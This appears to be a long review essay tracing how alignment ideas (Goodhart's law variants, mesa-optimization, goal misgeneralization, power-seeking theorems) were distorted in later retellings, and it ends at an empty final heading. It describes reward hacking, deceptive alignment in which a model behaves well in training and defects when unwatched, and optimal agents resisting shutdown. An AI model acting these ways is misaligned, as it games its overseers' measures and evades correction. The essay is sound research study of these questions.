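Garrabrant's advice to take the top scorer fails when the error follows a Cauchy distribution, because someone who scores 20 is then a worse choice than someone who scores 4. A true value near 20 is practically impossible, but an error that large is only unusual, so a score of 20 is almost certainly the result of one huge error and is almost no evidence of the person's true value. Garrabrant's post refers only to "some noise". Manheim and Garrabrant's version specifies normal noise, for which the advice is sound.

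*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. Suppose you select everything that scores above a cut-off, and keep raising the cut-off. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of what you select approaches the population average. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, that average grows without bound.

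They apply this to fine-tuning from human feedback, in which developers usually train a language model to maximize:

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

The *KL divergence* measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes the move. Developers hope the penalty will keep the model where the reward is fairly accurate. This can fail if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the model learns to produce outputs with rewards above some huge number t, but only with probability c/t. Its average reward rises by about c. As t increases, these outputs become rarer and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The model can therefore earn as high an average reward as you like, with almost no penalty, while being no more useful than the base model. If the error were light-tailed, the base model would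 produce such extreme outputs so rarely that producing them even occasionally would incur a large penalty.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, the networks that supply the reward: one built on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and another 16,000 texts written by a chatbot with Starling. The rewards mostly followed a rough bell curve, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings that Starling overrated, but found little to exploit. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

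This is mildly reassuring about those two networks. But in these proofs, light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably isn't. The theorem about the KL penalty failing doesn't require independence.

Later papers found that selecting by a proxy can do worse than gain nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, as in the table's last row. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the error depends on the goal, with enormous errors more likely for low-value options. Maximizing the proxy then pushes the goal to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random.

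### Retellings and the remedies they suggest

Most AI writing about the law uses the slogan. Rachel Thomas's *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, from September 2019, quoted it as Goodhart's law and applied it to the whole field of AI, because most current AI approaches optimize metrics. Specialists use it too. Kwa and colleagues quote it and credit Strathern, and *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, introduces it as an adage from policy-making. The slogan does little harm in technical papers, because the mathematics soon reintroduces both the proxy and the goal.

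EA Forum's wiki entry, which dates from 2022 or later, lists Garrabrant's post as further reading but doesn't use his distinctions. It defines the law as a proxy ceasing to be a good proxy once it "becomes the target of optimization pressure". This is better than the slogan because a proxy has to be a proxy for something, and *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* calls an almost identical sentence the standard definition. The wiki's only example is a case of gaming, in which a university promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish, so they publish flawed work or split one paper into three. A reader who takes this as typical would try to catch cheats or hide the promotion criteria, but neither helps when a score of 4 implies a true value of 2 without any cheating.

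A more misleading account appeared in a May 2026 explainer from TDWI (2026), an organization that teaches data management. It covers *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns high reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a simulated boat drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing its race, and a robot trained to move quickly made itself very tall and fell over. TDWI says such behaviour happens because proxies are always imperfect, and calls these cases "Goodhart's Law operating exactly as predicted".

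The explainer treats Goodhart's joke about monetary targets as a prediction about robots. It also conflates two variants. Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect proxy and is usually mild. The boat's failure fits extremal or causal Goodhart better, because training found an unusual way of driving that collected bonuses without getting the boat closer to the finish. A designer who thought the problem was noise might count the bonuses more accurately, but the boat would keep circling. Rewarding it for finishing would be more useful. TDWI also denies that these were failures of implementation, which could discourage designers from looking for a better reward.

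*What is Goodhart's law?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, gives a more faithful account. It credits Garrabrant with all four variants and recommends using several independent proxies for the regressional one. It also describes how IBM once paid programmers by the line, which encouraged bloated code. Using several proxies would not work well in that case, because programmers can learn to inflate a second measure as well.

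In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) begin with the 1975 sentence and analyse what happens when people game a prediction. A statistician fits a formula to honest past data and then publishes it, as a lender might do to score applicants for credit. Future applicants can alter their details, at some cost, to get a better score. Suppose the formula adds 2 points for each unit of some detail, and altering it by *a* units costs an applicant 2*a*². The applicant does best by altering it by half a unit, which gains one point and costs half a point. Everyone does the same, so the statistician can cancel the effect by subtracting one point from every score. The applicants have then wasted their effort, but any one of them who stopped alone would be worse off.

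Confusing the variants does the most harm here. Prediction formulas are usually checked by *cross-validation*, which means fitting the formula to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Garrabrant recommends this kind of check for regressional Goodhart, where it works because luck in the first part of the data doesn't carry over to the second. Hennessy and Goodhart report that it fails to detect gaming. The old data contains no gaming, so the formula passes the test and then overrates every new applicant.

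Confusing regressional with extremal Goodhart also leads to bad choices. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, a reader suggested that the "tails come apart" effect, in which the highest scorer on a proxy is seldom the best on the goal, belonged under extremal. Garrabrant replied that it belonged under regressional. With ordinary correlated quantities, hard selection merely fails to find the best option, and it makes the result worse only if something like the circular boundary is present. Someone who treated the normal example as extremal might choose a candidate with a score of 3 over one with a score of 4, and lose half a point of expected true value. Someone who treated the Wadlow example as regressional might put him on the team, expecting him to play only slightly worse than his height suggests.

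### No correction from the originators

The taxonomy lost content in later retellings, and neither Garrabrant nor Manheim appears to have publicly corrected any of them. The closest thing to a correction found so far is Garrabrant's reply, which answered one reader's question about his own post. Both had written that the law covers several phenomena, but they did so in 2017 and 2018, before the accounts described here.

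Goodhart writes that his remark was elevated into a serious part of the social sciences by others, "not by me", although he also thinks the concept is clearly valid. He treats the slogan as a restatement of his law. The fullest complaint about the slogan comes from Davies, a third party.

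## Mesa-optimization and inner alignment, from 2019

A network can score well in training while pursuing a goal that its designers didn't choose. In a June 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for one version of this problem, in which the trained network itself searches for ways to reach its goal. One of the five authors was Scott Garrabrant, who had written the Goodhart taxonomy. The terms soon spread to cases that the paper had excluded, partly through popular explainers and partly through the authors' own later use.

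### The definitions

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through options, such as plans or actions, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on how the system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, because gradient descent has adjusted them to make few mistakes but they don't search for ways to make fewer.

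Gradient descent does count as an optimizer, since it searches among possible parameters for ones that lower the loss. In the paper's terms it is the *base optimizer*, and the quantity it improves is the *base objective*. If it produces a network that also runs a search, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion the network uses to choose between options is its *mesa-objective*. The two searches fit together like this:

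training chooses the network whose behaviour scores highest on the base objective

the network chooses the behaviour that scores highest on its mesa-objective

Training scores only a network's behaviour, so it can select a network with the wrong mesa-objective if that objective leads to the right behaviour in training.

Inner alignment originally meant closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and outer alignment meant closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. A network that doesn't run a search has no mesa-objective, so it can't be inner misaligned in that sense, however badly it behaves.

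A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on every kind of input. It is *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on the training data but not elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate pseudo-alignment with imaginary cleaning robots. One aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, so it cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another aims to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust, and eventually vacuums up the soil of a potted plant. A third aims to reduce the amount of stuff that exists. It cleans only because it falsely believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and would stop once it learned that this isn't true.

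The paper also offers a toy model of why training might produce a network that searches. Training can prepare the network for each situation in advance, or it can build a network that works out what to do on the spot. The total help available in any one situation is then:

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Here P is the total effort that goes into training, N is the number of situations that each need a different response, x is how much searching the network does itself, and f(x) is the training effort needed to make it able to do that much. The paper gives no numbers, but suppose for illustration that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best value of x is 1. With ten it is 5, because the remaining training effort is divided among more situations, while the ability to search helps in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model is based on many questionable assumptions, and use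 it only to suggest that varied tasks favour mesa-optimizers.

### Deceptive alignment

*Deceptive alignment* is a kind of pseudo-alignment in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training in order to keep its own goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent makes five runs through a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, training changes its goal to A. An agent that goes to B on the first run therefore reaches it only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

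The paper gives three conditions that must all hold for this to happen:

1. The mesa-optimizer has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

Most chatbot lies don't meet these conditions. If a chatbot deceives customers because raters preferred confident answers, it is doing what training rewarded, which doesn't require a separate goal to protect. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment as a case of adversarial Goodhart, with the network as the adversary and its performance in training as the proxy.

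### What the paper left open

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the machine learning systems of 2019 didn't produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would. They asked readers to separate whether the three conditions are possible from whether they are likely. In their conclusion, they call the work "still only speculative" and list several possibilities. If mesa-optimizers are very unlikely, inner alignment isn't a concern. If they are likely and hard to prevent, both inner and outer alignment become critical. If they are likely but preventable, it may be better to build systems that don't search at all.

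The paper is less neutral about what would follow if mesa-optimizers did appear. It argues that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training would be pseudo-aligned, because training data usually fits many objectives and only one is right, and that more paths lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. But it also notes that a deceptive network must spend computation looking for chances to defect, which might put it at a disadvantage. A careful reader could still come away quite worried.

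### Two popular explanations

Scott Alexander's essay *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) explains an obscure meme about alignment, using the 2019 paper as its main source. Its running example is a robot trained to pick strawberries and put them in a metal bucket. The robot is trained on sunny days and actually learns to throw strawberries at the brightest thing around. The programmers then test it at night beside a streetlight. If the robot acts only on reflex, it throws a strawberry at the streetlight, and the programmers fix the problem. If it is a clever planner, it works out that they would change its goal if it did this, so it uses the bucket until nobody is watching and then starts throwing strawberries at the streetlight.

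Another explainer, on the EA Forum, is by someone who thought existing written accounts weren't simple enough for a broad audience. It compares an AI company's problem to that of shareholders hiring an executive. The shareholders may design a perfect incentive scheme and still hire someone who wants to harm the company but performs well until they have the job.

| | 2019 paper | Alexander | EA Forum explainer |
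|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system an optimizer | Internal search using an explicit objective | Planning, as opposed to reflexes | Selecting among possibilities, with results that random behaviour would hardly ever produce |
| Whether training will produce mesa-optimizers | Unknown | Possible "in theory", but later something to expect eventually | It "might" |
| When a network deceives its trainers | Only if three conditions hold | In a story that meets all three | When it behaves well in training so as to do what it wants later |

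Alexander doesn't treat every system that fails in a new environment as a mesa-optimizer, a mistake that retellings of the paper could easily make. He says that a network that tells dogs from cats isn't an optimizer, and he uses two strawberry pickers to show what difference planning makes. The EA Forum explainer loses part of the definition. It mentions searching through a space of possibilities, but then offers unlikely results as a sign that an optimizer may be at work, and says that simple AIs may not qualify because their behaviour isn't complex enough. Guessing would correctly label a hundred photographs as dogs or cats about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so a network that does this looks like an optimizer by the explainer's test, though it generally isn't one by the paper's definition.

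The explainer also describes the Irish elk, whose males grew ever larger antlers because females preferred them, possibly until the species died out. It presents this as a severe inner alignment failure by evolution. But by its own account, the males with huge antlers reproduced a lot, which is what evolution selects for, so the example doesn't show a gap between evolution's objective and a goal in an elk's brain. The explainer's other example, people who watch pornography but don't donate to sperm banks, fits the paper much better.

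A summary can also turn something that might happen into something that probably will. Alexander's essay does this in stages. He first says that gradient descent could create a mesa-optimizer in theory, and later that no full ones are known to exist. But he argues that planning is so useful that "we should expect gradient descent to stumble across them eventually", and he calls the deceptive strawberry picker "the most likely outcome". He may have meant this only within the scenario of the meme he was explaining. Even so, a reader would come away with a forecast that isn't in the paper. According to the paper, it is unclear when training would encourage a goal that extends beyond the next update. Alexander's robot simply acquires one, much as people think about the distant future without being rewarded for it. He also leaves out the drawbacks of deception and adds that inner alignment problems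 come "first", which isn't in the paper's conclusion.

Neither retelling widens deceptive alignment to cover every lie a model tells. Alexander, following the meme, says deception is more dangerous than "Goodharting", while the paper treats deceptive alignment as one form of Goodhart's law. But he uses "Goodharting" to mean gaming a score in ways that programmers can notice and fix, so the difference is more about terminology than about how dangerous deception is.

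Alexander also repeats an error from the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that *mesa* is Greek for "below" and so the opposite of *meta*, but a LessWrong reader pointed out that the Greek word means something closer to "inside" or "in the middle". Hubinger conceded that the justification was "somewhat sketchy" but defended the word as a new English coinage. An earlier name, "inner optimizer", had made readers imagine several small agents emerging inside a network, when the term was meant to refer to the whole network. Hubinger said "mesa-optimizer" caused much less of this confusion.

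### What the authors said afterwards

None of the five authors appears to have publicly corrected Alexander's essay or the EA Forum explainer, but two commented on how people were using their terms.

Vladimir Mikulik turned a 2019 talk into an informal introduction to the paper. Without relying on the word "mesa-optimizer", he explained its central distinction, that a system produced by optimization isn't necessarily optimizing for anything itself. A trained network doesn't normally use the reward when it acts, so it may pursue something else. The 2022 post "Reward is not the optimization target" makes a related point. Mikulik worried that readers would think mesa-optimizers were one very specific failure, when he meant the term as a way to discuss a general worry about learned goals. He didn't know how common this mistake was and asked to hear from anyone who had made it. One reader replied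 that they had "always thought" it was a very specific failure.

More than a year later, Mikulik wrote that he was increasingly convinced "mesa-optimisation" had been the wrong name. He preferred something like "learned goal-directedness", though he admitted it was a mouthful. This is the nearest thing to a correction in this case, but it doesn't fit the paper very well, because the paper does define a specific kind of system, one that searches using an explicit objective. Readers who thought the term was specific therefore had some support in the text.

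Hubinger defended the specific definition in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the end of a maze, where there is always a green arrow. An agent that aims for the end and one that aims for the arrow behave identically in training, so their behaviour can't show which of them training will produce. Hubinger said this depends on which internal workings the training process favours, for instance because they are simpler. To ask whether training favours optimizers, he needed a definition based on an optimizer's internal workings.

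He also answered readers who doubted that the paper's distinction between training and deployment applied to systems that never stop learning. He argued that every new input is a small deployment, because the network has to respond before anyone can correct it, and that further training helps only if the mistake wasn't catastrophic.

In the same interview, Hubinger described his paper more confidently than it was written. He told Filan that learned search was something "which we argue you should actually expect", because it is simple and generalizes well. The paper gives those reasons but ends by leaving the question open. Alexander's expectation that training will eventually find planners therefore overstates the 2019 text, but it fairly represents what one of its authors was saying by 2021. The interview supports only that part of Alexander's forecast, since Hubinger was talking about search,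 not deception.

### Confusion in the original

By 2020, people were using "inner alignment" for networks that might not search at all. Hubinger thought the original definitions had been precise but applied only when the model really is an optimizer. He objected that people "(including myself)" had begun using the terms outside that context.

He tried to clarify this in a post called *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*. The post calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is trying to do what humans want. It calls a mesa-optimizer inner aligned if the best policy for its mesa-objective is "impact aligned" with the base objective. The post defines an impact-aligned agent as one that takes no actions that humans would judge bad or dangerous.

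A critic on the Alignment Forum found the new definition of inner alignment unsatisfactory because it relates a policy to a base objective, while the post explains impact alignment only as a relation between an agent and humans. The critic also found a deeper problem in the 2019 paper. The base objective ranks networks, while the mesa-objective ranks the actions or plans that one network is considering, much as an examiner ranks students while a student ranks possible answers to a question. The two rankings can't be compared without a way to convert one into the other, and the critic argued that the paper never gives one.

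One commenter replied with an example of two robots, one trying to fill the world with paperclips and the other with staples. Each uses its goal only to choose its own actions, yet the goals conflict, and we can compare them by asking how each would rank the same states of the world. The same method works for the agent trained to reach red doors, because "reach a door" and "reach something red" both describe outcomes. The critic had already allowed that it might be possible to define a comparison case by case. The critic's objection seems right about the general definition, which needs a conversion the paper doesn't supply, but it hardly affects the paper's examples.

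Other researchers disagreed about which failures count as inner ones. If evolution is treated as the base optimizer, people who use contraception are inner misaligned on Hubinger's definition, because their goals differ from evolution's. John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on the same forums, argued that contraception doesn't show inner misalignment, because it didn't exist when human brains evolved and so evolution couldn't select against using it. He thought an inner failure had to be visible already in the training environment, and could happen only because training had stopped short of the optimum. On a podcast, Rohin Shah, who founded the Alignment Newsletter, defined inner alignment more broadly as a matter of how an AI behaves when circumstances change, whatever goes on inside it.

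Wentworth based part of his case on a definition Hubinger had once given in a comment, and thought Hubinger hadn't noticed what it implied. Hubinger answered that he had meant performance on all possible data, not just the training data. Since the people working most closely on the idea disagreed about what its originator's definition meant, the explainers can't be responsible for all the confusion.

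### Goal misgeneralization

Another LessWrong post argued that "mesa-optimizer" was too narrow a term and, according to a draft entry for Shah's newsletter, gave two examples. Humans would probably not qualify, because no part of the brain seems to contain an explicit objective function that we maximize. This is awkward for the 2019 paper, which uses humans as its main illustration, although a footnote warns that the analogy won't survive close scrutiny. The other example is a small network in a maze of keys and chests, which is rewarded for opening chests but learns to go to the nearest key. It behaves like an agent with the goal of collecting keys, but it is too simple to run a search. The post proposed using "malign generalization" for any case in which a system's abilities carry over to a new environment but its objective doesn't.

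Langosco, Koch and colleagues soon tested such cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When they moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

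They also built the maze with keys and chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing. In another maze, agents that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, although the training reward had not favoured colour over shape.

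Langosco and colleagues first called these results "objective robustness failures". They took the name *goal misgeneralization* from Shah, Varma and colleagues, who define it by behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but behave consistently with some other goal. Shah and colleagues say that the definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, or rely on the "structural assumptions" of the 2019 paper.

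"Goal Misgeneralization" (2022) gives an example involving Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues about sums such as "j + o − 6", in which the computer asks for the values of the two unknowns and then answers. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking the user at least one question. The result holds whether or not the model was searching for anything, and whatever criterion it used.

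Shah and colleagues say what they have dropped from the 2019 paper, so they don't misrepresent it. That paper had already described a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". The new term lets researchers study that failure without first settling whether a network is an optimizer, which in 2019 was hard to establish for any network. But it drops the 2019 paper's explanation of how the failure arises. It also excludes deceptively aligned networks that haven't defected yet, because they still behave in tests as their designers intended.

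*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) restores some of the internal structure. It describes "internally-represented goals", which can be implicit and don't require explicit planning. It also explains why the difference between a wrong goal and incompetence matters to developers. If a robot plans badly because it predicts the results of its actions poorly, better predictions will help. If it has the wrong goal, better predictions may make matters worse, because it will pursue that goal more competently.

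### Mesa-optimizers found in transformers

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) studied how small networks predict sequences of numbers. *Transformers* are the type of neural network behind most current language models. Someone who knew the word "mesa-optimization" from Alexander's strawberry picker might have expected, from the title, evidence of networks with secret plans.

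Their question was how a transformer can learn from its input while its parameters stay fixed. Suppose that the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and that the network predicts each number by multiplying the previous one by Φ. The error on the numbers already seen is:

½ × (2 − 1Φ)² + ½ × (4 − 2Φ)²

If Φ starts at 0, the slope of this error is −10. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 moves Φ to 2, so the network predicts 8. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single layer of a simplified transformer can take such a step as it processes the sequence. They then trained networks of this kind to predict the next item and found that the one-layer versions had learned to take this step almost exactly. For more realistic transformers, they found that several layers predicted about as well as the same number of steps of an improved version of gradient descent.

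Von Oswald and colleagues borrowed the term "mesa-optimizer" to emphasize that the network learns its optimization method through training. In their sense, the mesa-objective is the prediction error on one sequence, which is nearly the same as the base objective and gives the network no reason to deceive anybody. The usage has some basis in the 2019 paper, where Hubinger and colleagues named research on networks that learn how to learn as the existing work closest to producing mesa-optimizers. But von Oswald and colleagues apply the word to a mechanism inside the network, which is the reading that Hubinger and colleagues had warned against. Alexander's statement that no full mesa-optimizers existed was about planners with goals, so these results don't contradict it.

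### Later papers

Later papers also define the terms differently. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) defines inner alignment as making sure that a trained policy adheres to the preferences its reward describes, without mentioning a learned optimizer. It treats goal misgeneralization as one type of inner alignment failure. This usage is close to Shah's broad meaning, but under the 2019 definition, goal misgeneralization in a network that doesn't search would not be an inner alignment failure.

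*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mainly contrasts goal misgeneralization with goal misspecification, which it says is also known as outer alignment failure. It illustrates misgeneralization with an agent that learns to go to the end of a level when it should collect a coin. It notes that both problems can occur together, because an AI may generalize badly from an objective that was already wrong.

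"Mesa-optimization" was still in use in September 2026, when *The Veto Variable* presented it and goal misgeneralization as separate ways of ending up with a bad goal. It used the word to mean a learned optimizer whose objective diverges from the training objective. This keeps the learned optimizer, which the 2024 definition of inner alignment had dropped, but makes the divergence part of the definition. In the 2019 paper, a mesa-optimizer could also be robustly aligned.

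## A theorem about power-seeking, from 2019

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how an agent would act if it pursued its goal perfectly, whereas researchers on mesa-optimization study what goal a trained network will end up with. They proved that in certain environments, keeping options open is best for most goals. Some readers have taken this as proof that advanced AI will seek power.

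Before the theorem, Bostrom and others had argued in words for the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate ones useful, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. Critics suspected that people were projecting human drives onto machines. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and co-authors including Rohin Shah of the Alignment Newsletter wanted to know whether this convergence could follow from the structure of an environment alone.

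### A small case

The theorem is about *Markov decision processes*. Each consists of a list of situations (called states), the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The main result concerns agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, so any reward they earn on the way to where they end up doesn't affect the average.

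Suppose an agent can shut itself down for good, or stay on and settle permanently in state A, B or C. The optimal policy is to go wherever the reward is highest. If someone draws the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, ties practically never happen and each state is equally likely to come out best:

chance that shutting down is optimal = 1/4

chance that staying on is optimal = 3/4

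With 999 other end states instead of three, staying on would be best 99.9% of the time. In the four-state example, shutdown is the best end state a quarter of the time, the same as A. Staying on is best more often because it rules out only one end state, while shutting down rules out three.

The theorem doesn't assume that rewards are random. Any four different numbers, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Six of these put the 9 on shutdown, and 18 put it on another state. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in this sense. Whatever numbers you start with, at least as many arrangements favour the larger group of end states as favour the smaller one.

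The proof requires the larger group to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some labels turns the smaller group into part of the larger. Here, swapping shutdown with A turns every arrangement in which shutdown is best into one in which A is best, so shutdown can't be best in more arrangements than the other three states combined.

Turner and colleagues define *power* as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over a range of reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down can expect 1/2. One that can still choose among three end states can expect the highest of three draws, which is 3/4 on average. (This is an average reward, and only by coincidence the same number as the probability above.)

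The title's claim doesn't follow from the definitions alone, and an appendix describes an environment where it fails. The agent there can take a route that keeps three end states open or one that leads more directly to two of them. The first route gives the agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is a detour unless the best end state is the one that only this route reaches, so it is optimal only a third of the time.

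### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't show which policy training will produce. Gradient descent rarely finds an optimal policy, and being able to reach an outcome in principle may be of little use to an agent that can't work out how. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery. Some policy has you pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win.

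The theorem also doesn't predict which rewards developers will use. The figure of 3/4 comes from counting every arrangement equally, but developers choose rewards for a purpose. If they put the 9 on shutdown, the optimal policy is always to shut down. A forum commenter gave a more extreme example, a game of up to a million steps that gives a reward only for quitting at one particular step. At the first step, playing on is optimal under all but one of the million possible reward functions. The theorem doesn't rule out a developer training an agent to quit at step 436.

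The symmetry condition is also easy to overlook. Turner and colleagues apply their result to the video game Pac-Man, where dying at once leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of end states within reach. Another commenter pointed out that if even one ghost moves at random, no policy can guarantee any particular final position. The exact copy the theorem needs then doesn't exist. Turner and colleagues warn in the paper that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet.

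Most of these limits are in the paper. It notes that trained policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Its conclusion says that the results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

Other passages encourage the stronger reading. The introduction calls optimal policies "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. Turner and colleagues "expect the key conclusions to generalize" beyond optimal policies, and they write that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could. A reader who concluded that powerful AI will resist shutdown would be going only a little further than they did.

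### Retellings with and without optimality

Whether a summary is accurate also depends on which version of the paper it describes. The second version stated as a theorem that far-sighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources, but by the seventh, dated 1 June 2021, this had become a conjecture. A summary that reported the claim as proved would have been faithful to the second version.

Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* contains the clearest example of a lost condition. A machine-written summary there uses the phrase "would naturally pursue resources and power", which omits both the condition of optimality and the minority of reward functions that favour shutdown. The wiki's copy of the paper has a footnote citing something Turner wrote in 2022, so the summary probably dates from that year or later, when resource acquisition was no longer one of the paper's theorems.

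Academic accounts are more careful. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) describes several such theorems as attempts to formalize the idea that artificial agents are likely to seek power. He doesn't mention optimality there, but he is describing the theorems' purpose, and he then argues that the leading ones face five challenges. In his own later summary, Turner keeps the optimality condition, writing that most reward functions "have an optimal policy which seeks power" in environments the agent can fully observe.

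Clear, dated examples of people treating the theorem as a forecast are scarcer than warnings against doing so. By mid-2021, one reader who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper had advised in a forum comment that nobody should cite it as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. The reader thought the title could give that impression, and said that a prominent critic of AI safety arguments had already taken an early version for a formalization of instrumental convergence.

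One of the paper's authors, evidently Turner, replied that he still agreed with the advice but thought the revised paper had made it unnecessary. He had already taken more care over caveats than he could recall seeing in most work, and wrote that "at some point, you're hedging too much".

### Retargetable decision-makers

The follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), dropped the assumption of optimality. In it, Turner and Tadepalli trace the tendency to seek power to a more general property, retargetability. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* if changing one of its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

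Their simplest example has a setting that can be any whole number from 1 to 6. The procedure picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It has no goal and maximizes nothing, but it is retargetable because changing the setting from 1 to any other number changes its choice from A to B. Five of the six settings lead to B, so if A is death and B is staying alive, most settings keep the agent alive. The result doesn't apply to a "stubborn" procedure that picks A whatever the setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

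The new theorems cover agents that maximize expected utility, minimize it, or accept any option that is good enough. In training, the setting can be the reward function, because developers use the same algorithm to train for many different behaviours. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetable training procedures may eventually produce real-world agents that seek power over humans.

This restores part of the popular reading, since the argument no longer requires an optimal agent. But the theorems cover reinforcement learning only under certain modelling assumptions, and they are still about how many settings lead to an outcome. Five out of six settings lead to B, but that proportion can't be used to predict the result when a developer deliberately chooses setting 1.

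### Turner's warnings

In a September 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner was already using the first paper to argue against designing AI to maximize an objective. He called objective maximization an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties we would want from a transformative AI, and said that this view relied on the theorem. The argument is about what to avoid building, so it doesn't depend on predicting what training will produce.

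He criticized the first paper most sharply when he announced the follow-up, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2022. By then he was working on shard theory, an account of how training shapes a network's values. He wrote that the first paper makes the "reward is the optimization target" mistake "super strongly", meaning that it treats the reward used in training as the trained agent's goal. He thought optimal policies were a misleading way to think about alignment. He had hesitated to share even the new result, because he thought common worries about utility maximization were subtly misguided and that publishing it would "just make it worse".

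Turner gave this warning without retracting the first paper. In the same post, he said he was still proud of the paper and thought it well written within its scope. He had also added disclaimers to it. According to the footnote in Longterm Wiki's copy, the paper assumes that "reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals", which is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others.

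That footnote goes further than the limitations stated in the conference paper. Saying that trained policies are rarely optimal suggests that an agent pursues reward but falls short, so better training would bring its behavior closer to what the theorem describes. But the coin-game agents described earlier scored well in training without learning to go for the coin. You can't use a theorem about what earns the most reward to predict what such an agent will do in a new level, however high its training score.

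Turner criticized his own paper more than the people who summarized it. By the definitions used here, he was revising his view of the original rather than correcting a retelling. He seems to have come closest to a correction in the 2021 reply, where he agreed that the paper shouldn't be cited as a formal proof.

By 20 February 2024, he had published *Dreams of AI alignment*, a post about technical terms that suggest more than anyone has shown. His list includes "optimal" and "power-seeking", two of the main words in the title of his own paper, though he doesn't mention the theorem. He wrote that arguments about the risk of AI accidents depend largely on "subtle word games", and added in the comments that he had probably lost about 3,000 hours to them. The later version on his website, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, keeps both terms but omits the sentence about word games.

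Several commenters agreed that the words were suggestive but denied that the case for risk depended on them. One said that a well-known argument that uses "reward" would work just as well with the phrase "thing that resulted in reinforcement" instead. The theorem's proof would likewise be unchanged if you renamed the theorem "reward-maximizing policies usually end up in the larger group of end states", but far fewer people would take it for a forecast.

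Turner went further on 5 March 2024 in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He wrote that there was no good evidence or argument that future language models would become an existential risk without anyone directing them towards a large-scale task. He was still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them such tasks.

### How later work treats the question

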